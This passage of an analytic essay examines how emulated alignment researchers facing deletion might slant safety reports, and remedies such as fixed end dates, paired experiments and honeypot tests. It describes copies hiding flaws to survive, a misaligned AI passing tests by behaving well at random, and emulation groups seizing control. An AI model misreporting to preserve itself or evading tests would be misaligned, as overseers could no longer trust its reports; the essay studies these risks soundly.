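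The copy could still exaggerate its difficulties to get more time. The outsiders would do better to set the date before the run begins and extend it only for delays the copy could not have caused, such as a hardware failure.

### Journals that accept studies in advance

The *registered report* is a closer parallel to an ending that does not depend on the findings. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers of this type of article assess the question and the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can add exploratory analyses later but need the editor's approval for even minor changes to the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it.

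*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found that the registered reports supported their hypotheses less often.

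The difference of 52 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but neither study assigned researchers to a format at random. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, or to repeat experiments they doubt. Part of the difference may also come from what journals and researchers choose to publish rather than how anyone analyses data. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of the trials were positive, 67% of the published ones would be positive, even if every researcher had reported honestly. A company could create the same bias by circulating only the reassuring reports from its copies.

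A public plan without the promise of publication seems to achieve less. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had a registered plan with similar studies that did not, and found that the share of positive results was no lower in the registered studies. One possible reason is that researchers often depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 registered plans with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one.

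The company could combine an ending that does not depend on the copy's findings with a research plan agreed on day 1. The ending would remove the reward for slanting the results, and the plan would make slanting them harder, for instance by stating when the copy could exclude a model and how many models it had to test.

There is also some evidence that a guarantee does not make researchers careless. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes a comparison in which readers rated papers without knowing their format. Registered reports scored as well as or better than ordinary papers on all 19 measures of quality. But reviewers had already had a chance to improve the registered reports' plans, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose that format.

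### What can still depend on the findings

Guaranteed publication does not remove every reward for a positive result. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings received more citations in both formats. Similarly, a copy guaranteed 30 days may still care what the company does afterwards.

An emulated researcher may care most about later copies of itself. Suppose it agrees with Parfit and sees a fresh run of its saved state as nearly as good as its own survival. If it values that run at 100, and expects the company to start one 80% of the time after a report of "sound" but only 20% of the time after "flawed", then falsely reporting "sound" raises its expected value by 60. The belief that makes deletion easier to accept therefore also gives the researcher a stake in whether its saved state is run again. To avoid rewarding a false report, the company could decide in advance how often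 it will use each saved state, or choose researchers for later work by their accuracy on problems with known answers, including unwelcome ones.

The copy may also not believe that the company will follow the rule. In the earlier example, the copy lost 10 by mentioning a suspicion and 6 by keeping quiet. Under a promise of 30 days, silence saves it 10 only if the company would break the promise after hearing the suspicion. So the copy has a selfish reason to keep quiet only if it thinks the chance of this is above 60%. It can seriously doubt the company and still do better by speaking up. But if it valued its life ten times as much, with everything else the same, any chance above 6% would give it a selfish reason to keep quiet.

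To make the promise more credible, the company could give an outside organisation control of the computer. The original could read the contract and question that organisation before engineers made the saved state, so every copy would start with a memory of having checked. But a copy could not be sure that nothing had changed since.

A promise to run a copy for 30 days may be hardest to keep when the company cancels the copy's project. If the copy demonstrates a fatal flaw on day 10, the company may abandon the method, and a manager will ask why it should pay for another 20 days. If the money comes from the project's budget, cancelling the project ends the run. Keeping the promise to 50 copies would take 1,000 more days of computing, so the company should set the money aside before it starts them. It could store copies instead of deleting them, but it would have to treat them the same way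 whether their news was good or bad.

The company can at least make cancellation depend less on a manager's mood by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify it. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the monitoring committee works on the principle that a difference of at least three standard errors may be needed to halt or change the trial. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large in about one analysis in 370.

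### Two hundred copies of one researcher

Copying would allow experimenters to compare threatened and unthreatened copies of the same researcher, as suggested earlier, which nobody can do with living scientists.

Suppose experimenters choose a safety method with a flaw they know about and start 200 copies of an emulated researcher from one saved state. If every copy received the same input, all those under the same rule might behave identically, and 100 of them would provide no more evidence than one. The experimenters therefore vary details such as the order of the files and the AI models available for testing. They tell a randomly chosen half of the copies that they will be deleted if they report "flawed" on day 10. They tell the other half that their end date does not depend on what they report.

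Suppose 60% of the threatened copies and 45% of the others report "sound". The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29. The threat probably caused some false reports, but its effect could be tiny or very large.

The experimenters could get a more precise answer by pairing the copies and giving both members of each pair the same files and models. Suppose the two copies agree in 75 of the 100 pairs, only the threatened copy says "sound" in 20, and only its partner does in 5. The gap is still 15 points, but the interval narrows to about 6 to 24. The experimenters could also give each unthreatened copy the same end date as its partner, regardless of its own report. Both groups would then run for the same length of time, and only the threatened copies could affect the end dates.

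Detecting smaller effects would take many more copies. Without using pairs, the experimenters would need about 1,560 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 45%.

If copies are people, the experiment is very hard to justify. In the example, 40 of the threatened copies correctly report the flaw, and the experimenters would have to delete them for telling the truth. If the experimenters spared those 40, they would have lied to 100 copies, and any later copy that found out would have less reason to trust a promise about its own ending. The experimenters could start with learned imitations, but a brain emulation might respond differently. Or they could offer copies an extra week for reporting "sound" instead of threatening deletion, which would be kinder but reveal less about the fear of deletion.

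Testing 200 copies of one researcher would also show only how that person responds to the threat of deletion. Shulman warns that some lessons from experiments on copies would depend on the peculiarities of the person copied. A different researcher might ignore the threat or be far more frightened by it. Starting 20 copies of each of ten researchers would give a rougher estimate for each person but show how much people differ.

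A company that plans to run only this researcher may not need to know about anyone else. But the result would still apply mainly to the saved state the experimenters tested. A copy that has worked for 25 days may react differently from one that has just started.

### Review by siblings and outsiders

The company could ask a sibling (another copy started from the same saved state) to review each report. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the review adds little if both copies would misreport on the same occasions. An ending rule that does not depend on the findings removes one shared reason to misreport, but the siblings would still share the same training, favourite theories and habits, so they would tend to overlook the same flaws.

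An outsider can be a more useful reviewer than a copy's sibling, even if the outsider is less skilled. Suppose a copy examines 100 flawed methods and misses 20 of the flaws, 15 of them because of a blind spot it shares with its siblings. A sibling might find 4 of the other 5, leaving 16 undetected. An outsider with different blind spots who finds only 70% of such flaws would find 14 of the 20, leaving 6.

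A sibling is still well suited to checking for slips. It works as fast as the copy, can repeat every calculation, and knows where the original tends to cut corners. If the company wants equally fast reviewers with different weaknesses, it could use emulations of other people. Shulman proposes something similar for enforcing treaties between states that distrust each other. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and every member would have its own way of raising the alarm.

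Outside reviewers can have interests of their own. The FDA advises against appointing people with strong views about a treatment to the committee that monitors its trial, even if they have no money at stake. By the same reasoning, the company should not choose a reviewer who invented the safety method or a rival to it.

Living reviewers might need days to check what a copy running at Hanson's thousandfold speed had done in less than an hour, so they could check only a tenth of the reports, chosen at random, by repeating the tests from the raw data. A one-in-ten chance of detection would do little to deter a copy that could gain 60 by lying and lose 100 if caught. That chance is more likely to be enough when the ending rule has already removed the gain from lying.

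The reviewers might still miss a doubt that the copy never wrote down. If the run had a fixed length, they could question the copy in the time it had left, but at a thousand times human speed, 20 days of free time would pass in 29 minutes. The operator could solve this by slowing the copy to human speed once it had reported. The copy would still have its 20 days, using about the same total computing, and could answer the reviewers' questions during that time.

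## Hiding the ending, shortening the run, or choosing people who accept deletion

A company that wants to keep its ending rule could try hiding the rule from the copy, making each run so short that the copy has little to lose, or emulating somebody who doesn't mind being deleted. A copy that doesn't know bad news will end its run has no reason to avoid reporting it. In the earlier inequality, hiding the rule shrinks the difference that the copy perceives between qF and qS. Shortening the run or choosing a more accepting person reduces V, the value the copy puts on continuing.

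### Emma's holiday

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers hide a great deal from her. The company OpenMind builds her around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of their brains, and engineers adjust her until she thinks as well as an ordinary adult. They often erase her memories and return her to earlier, more productive states. They find that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. For research, they let her divide a problem into parts and give each part to a copy of herself that exists just long enough to solve it and report the answer.

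Emma is fictional, so her productivity is no evidence that the holiday story would work on a real emulation. Bradley and Saad don't specify what her research copies know about their own endings. But a company might tell a researcher the same story because a copy that thinks it is back from holiday expects to be at work next month, and won't think of its current report as its last.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in at least ten ways, including deceiving her and destroying her copies. OpenMind deceives her on a vast scale, mainly to learn whether she would behave well outside the laboratory rather than for her own good. They point out that we already condemn much smaller lies, such as falsely claiming military service to gain some advantage. They compare deleting Emma's copies to killing innocent scientists because their abilities might one day cause a catastrophe. OpenMind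 can hardly claim self-defence, since many of the copies it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone, and it created any danger the others posed.

A company that hid only the ending would have a better excuse for lying than OpenMind has, because it would spare the copy a month of dread. But it would also be lying to get a more useful report, and the copy would lose the chance to object or to choose how to spend its last evening. Nor does the excuse answer the objection to destroying the copy, which loses just as much if it never sees its deletion coming. Storing copies instead would help less than it seems, according to Bradley and Saad, because someone would still have to decide what eventually happens to them.

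The company might ask the original's permission to mislead her copies. If she agrees before the engineers make the saved state, every copy will remember agreeing and will be suspicious of any holiday. If she agrees afterwards, the copies won't have agreed to be misled.

Hiding the ending can also damage the research. Suppose the copy has a vague suspicion about the safety method on its last evening. It may put off writing the suspicion down because it expects to be back on Monday, but it would have good reason to record it if it knew it was about to be deleted and had nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

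### Clues that a researcher would notice

Emma could work out that she is in a test, since she is as self-aware as a person. An alignment researcher would be even harder to fool, because part of her job is designing tests that AI models cannot recognise. She would also know that engineers had scanned her brain.

If a living colleague took ten minutes to answer a question, a copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of nearly a week. An experiment that took an hour on an ordinary computer would seem to the copy to take about 42 days, longer than its whole assignment. The copy would have fewer clues at human speed, but it might still notice that the AI models it was testing were newer than any it remembered, or that it could never meet a friend for lunch. The company could fake some of this, but faking the AI models would spoil the research.

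The company also has to fool every copy. If 200 copies each have a 1% chance of discovering the truth, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. That copy might mention it in notes that later copies read. The company could delete the passage, but then its researchers would be working from censored records.

A copy that discovered the deception would doubt everything else the company had told it. In the earlier example, a copy had a selfish reason to hide a suspicion only if it put the chance of a broken promise above 60%. A copy that trusted the company might put that chance at 5%, then raise it to 80% after catching the company in an elaborate lie about its whole situation. Further assurances would be unlikely to change its mind. Even if the company later adopted an ending that did not depend on the findings, it could still get slanted reports, because the copies would not believe the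 change was real.

### Not knowing which run is real

One use of memory erasure does not require lying. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a developer who must decide whether to deploy an AI system that may secretly have different goals from hers. She cannot punish it, but she can run tests that look exactly like the real task and erase the system's memory after each one. The system knows she does this but never knows whether it is in a test.

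Suppose the developer deploys the system only if it behaves well in every test. If a misaligned system always behaves well, she deploys it, but it never does what it wants. If it always misbehaves, she never deploys it. So its best strategy is to behave well some of the time, at random. Suppose it would gain as much by misbehaving after deployment as it would lose by behaving well. With one test, its best strategy is to behave well 25% of the time, which is also its chance of passing. With nine tests, the best rate rises to 45%, but its chance of passing them all is less than one in a thousand.

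Chen and colleagues' system has the goal of affecting the world and no fear of deletion. Erasing a copy's memory would not remove such a fear, because each run would still end. But it could make dishonesty much riskier. Suppose that nine of every ten assignments are tests in which the company already knows the method's flaw. In the tests, the company deletes copies that hide the flaw and keeps honest ones running. In the real assignment, it continues 20% of runs after a report of "flawed" and 80% after "sound". A copy that has found a flaw and cannot tell whether its assignment is a test then has a 92% chance of continuing if it reports the flaw and an 8% chance if it hides it. This would require ten times as many assignments, plus the computing needed to keep honest copies running.

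The company can tell the copy all this without defeating the purpose, whereas a copy that learned the truth about Emma's holiday would stop believing in it. Hanson similarly expects ems to agree to being placed sometimes in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. He thinks an em in an unusual situation would suspect a simulation and therefore be especially loyal and reliable. The original could consent to such tests before engineers saved her state, and it would do no harm if every copy remembered her consent.

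The tests have to be convincing, though perhaps not perfect. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can screen out misaligned systems that notice clues about whether they are being tested, as long as every clue has some chance of appearing in a test. That condition may be hard to meet in research, because the company can check an answer only if somebody already knows it. A copy working on a plainly unsolved problem could therefore infer that nobody was checking its answer. Unpublished results would make good tests, but the supply is limited.

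Chen and colleagues also consider leaving the system's memory intact and choosing the number of tests at random. This can work as well as erasing its memory if the developer commits to the plan in advance. If she can change her mind, the plan fails for the same reason that cooperation fails in a repeated game with a known last round. A system that remembers every test can tell that the last possible round must be real, so it will misbehave then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so the tests never improve her decision.

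### Work that fits into an hour

On Parfit's view, a copy that runs for only an hour has few memories of its own to lose. If the 30-day assignment takes 300 working hours, the company could divide it among 300 copies that run for an hour each. If each copy is a separate person, this would replace one death with 300. But if the researcher agrees with Parfit, each copy will have much less reason to slant its work than one copy would have after a month. Many of the copies also wouldn't know which verdict their part of the work supported.

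Someone still has to combine the 300 answers into a verdict. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma divides the problem herself and presumably also combines the answers. The copy that does this has to follow the whole project, so it runs much longer than the others and knows which verdict the company hopes for. Short runs therefore leave the conflict of interest with the copy whose judgement matters most. The company could address this by giving that copy a fixed end date.

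Short runs also waste time. If each copy spends 20 minutes reading its predecessors' notes, only 40 minutes of every hour go into the work, and the project needs 450 copies instead of 300. Shulman's repeated saves would spare the copies most of the initial reading, but they could share later discoveries with the others only through notes.

Some work resists division altogether. Hanson thinks that a single em or a small team might spend a whole subjective lifetime building one software system. Several parts of safety research look just as hard to divide:

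- **Finding the right question.** A researcher may need weeks of failed experiments before she realises that the company has asked about the wrong danger.
- **Following a long argument.** If a proof takes an hour to understand, an hour-long copy has no time left to improve it.
- **Connecting distant observations.** Suppose one AI model behaves oddly in the first week and another in the fourth. If each copy records such an oddity half of the time, both will appear in the notes only a quarter of the time.
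- **Abandoning a theory.** Every fresh copy starts with the beliefs in the saved state. It can read that a favourite theory failed, but it has not spent a month watching it fail.
- **Judging how much to trust the result.** A researcher's confidence often depends on small details of how the work went, which she may never have thought to write down.

Nobody can yet test how much research would suffer if it were divided among copies of one person. Notes might work better than this list suggests, since the copies would share the original's vocabulary and habits and could guess what a hastily written sentence meant.

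### Spurs

The best-known version of the short run is Hanson's spurs, copies that an em makes at the start of the working day and that retire or end by the end of it. Retirement reduces what a spur stands to lose only if the spur expects it to last, and Hanson notes that instability in em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. A spur that retired to a thousandth of human speed would experience only about five weeks in a century.

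Some jobs depend on deletion. Hanson suggests that two ems could each send a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur shows the other some secret information. Only a yes or no comes out, and the spurs are deleted. One em can thus prove that the other would agree with him if she knew what he knew, without revealing the secret. A company could let an outsider's emulation inspect a confidential safety method this way. But a yes or no can't convey the inspector's doubts, and once the spurs are deleted, nobody can ask how close the decision was.

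Some readers doubt that ems would accept the arrangement. A reviewer at Computational Complexity suggests that if ems really are human emulations, they may not want a short life followed by a long retirement. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying less on ems' rationality than on culture, which can pressure people into "finding ways to be okay" with what is required of them. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes ending copies as a potentially huge source of conflict, though it adds that spurs with so little computing time could do little to save themselves.

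Hanson's reply offers little help to the first company that emulates a researcher. The researcher will have grown up in a culture that treats death as a disaster, and her copies will remember that upbringing. Even if ems later developed a culture that accepted deletion, they might have done so by believing what was convenient, which is a bad habit for a researcher whose job is to find flaws.

### Groups that would sacrifice their members

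Shulman relies more on choosing suitable people. He imagines "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for shared aims, and he thinks some people already have beliefs that would lead them to accept it. Besides people who agree with Parfit, he mentions a soldier willing to die for her country, who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might give up her place to an emulation that would do more good.

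Training could then strengthen these attitudes, and Shulman argues that even a fairly selfish person would want this training. Suppose she cares only about her future copies, B and C, and cares about them equally. Things will probably go better for them overall if each of them also cares about both equally, so she has a reason to have them trained that way.

For a copy like this, V is close to zero, so it has no selfish reason to slant a report. But the threat of deletion cannot keep it honest either, since it would lose nothing it values. Only its conscience would stop it from telling a lie that serves the group. Suppose the members believe the world will be safer if their company releases its AI model before a careless rival does. They all then have the same motive to approve a doubtful safety method, and the company will learn little by asking another member for a second opinion.

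Shulman warns of a much larger danger, that such a group could override human values. It could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies that share the same values, and replace each copy before its views could change. This would make it easier for a single power to control the world. Such a power might enforce a liberal constitution, or it might create a permanent totalitarian state. But Shulman thinks these groups could also enforce treaties and restrain a competition between emulations that might destroy much of what people value. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should avoid creating them, and recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations with great care.

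In his example of how such a group might think about risk, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism would see this loss, which ordinary people would consider a catastrophe, as no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day. A researcher who had come to see losses this way might be a poor judge of how much danger an AI model should be allowed to pose to people, who cannot be replaced from a saved state.

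Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He observes that teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty while nations rarely do, and he expects that detecting and correcting differences in values across a large group would take a lot of resources. Replacing every copy with a fresh one from a single version would also slow innovation. Copies that had adapted to different jobs might have no easy way to merge what they had learned, and the version that was best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also argues that evolution and culture have already made people good at belonging to loyal teams, so making them still more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

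He also thinks an easier arrangement would provide most of the benefits. Before it is created, an em could agree to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer pay its way. Finding people who will peacefully accept such a deal should take much less selection than finding people devoted to a group.

Hanson's argument about scale is a reasonable objection to Shulman's fear of world domination, but it is less reassuring about a single company. He accepts that copies of one highly trained em would find it easier to agree on values, and a few hundred copies of one researcher are closer to a team than to a nation. His suggestion about mental agility is a guess. Evolution never favored people who accept deletion, because people could not be copied, so the attitude might do little harm to mental agility. As the earlier discussion of consent showed, a copy can also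 sincerely accept a deal at the start and still want to go on living when the time comes.

### Whether the company still gets the researcher it trusted

Choosing only people who accept deletion leaves fewer candidates. Suppose a company would consider 200 alignment researchers, and ten of them truly don't mind being deleted. If that attitude is unrelated to research ability, the best of the 200 will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the group's average ability and the best of the ten about 1.5, so the company would give up a good deal of skill.

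Willingness to accept deletion may well be connected with other traits also. Caplan asks why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Such a person might accept the company's favourite conclusion as calmly as deletion. Someone who accepts deletion because Parfit persuaded them might be as stubborn and careful as any other scientist. Nobody seems to have compared the judgement or caution of people who would and would not accept deletion, so a company would have to examine each candidate's reasons.

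Feygin and colleagues' long list of desirable traits for the first person to be emulated does not include willingness to be deleted. They want someone who is happy with life, thinks independently and is good at finding problems as well as solving them. Such a person may have more to lose from deletion than most. They also want someone who dislikes conflict, which could be a drawback in a researcher who may have to tell her employer that its method does not work.

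Candidates may also hide a fear of deletion if they hope for a form of immortality, which Feygin and colleagues describe as the main benefit of being emulated. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 volunteers truly accept deletion, and an interview passes 90% of them but also 10% of everyone else. Then 45 people who accept deletion will pass, along with 95 who do not. The company's own staff would be no easier to assess. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the research team and their families, who would feel pressure to volunteer.

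Copies are easier to test than volunteers. Following Shulman, the company could stage situations, such as telling a copy that the operator is about to delete it, and watch how the copy reacts. But the company would then be treating the copies much as OpenMind treats Emma.

If the company cannot find people with the attitude it wants, it could try to train that attitude into a copy. OpenMind's engineers make Emma feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. A copy trained this way might never worry about deletion, but it might also avoid other uncomfortable thoughts, including the thought that its employer's method is unsafe.

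A gentler proposal is to create a mind that welcomes its own ending. Bradley and Saad discuss an example from the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe. Its makers design it to want, above all, to dive into the sun and send back what it learns, and it joyfully approves of having been made that way. Even if creating Sun Probe is acceptable, which Bradley and Saad doubt, an emulation is different because its makers cannot give it suitable values from the start. They have to alter a mind that already has its own values, and they cannot get its free consent to a process designed to produce that consent.

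They also doubt that anyone could change one attitude and leave the rest of a mind intact. They cite a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. A brain emulation might not respond the same way, but the result is a clear warning about training a learned imitation.

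If engineers reward copies for saying that they accept deletion, they may teach a frightened copy to hide its fear. The copy would then have learned to tell its employer what the employer wants to hear, which is the habit the engineers most need it to avoid.

The company trusts the copy because of what the original did over many years, but that record is not evidence about a copy whose attitudes engineers have since altered. The company could gather new evidence by asking trained and untrained copies to review the same methods with known flaws, under a fixed end date so that neither group could gain by slanting its work. If untrained copies missed 10% of the flaws and trained ones missed 15%, it would take nearly 700 varied trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would also measure only how well the copies find flaws that somebody already knows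 about, while the company wants a researcher who can find unknown ones.
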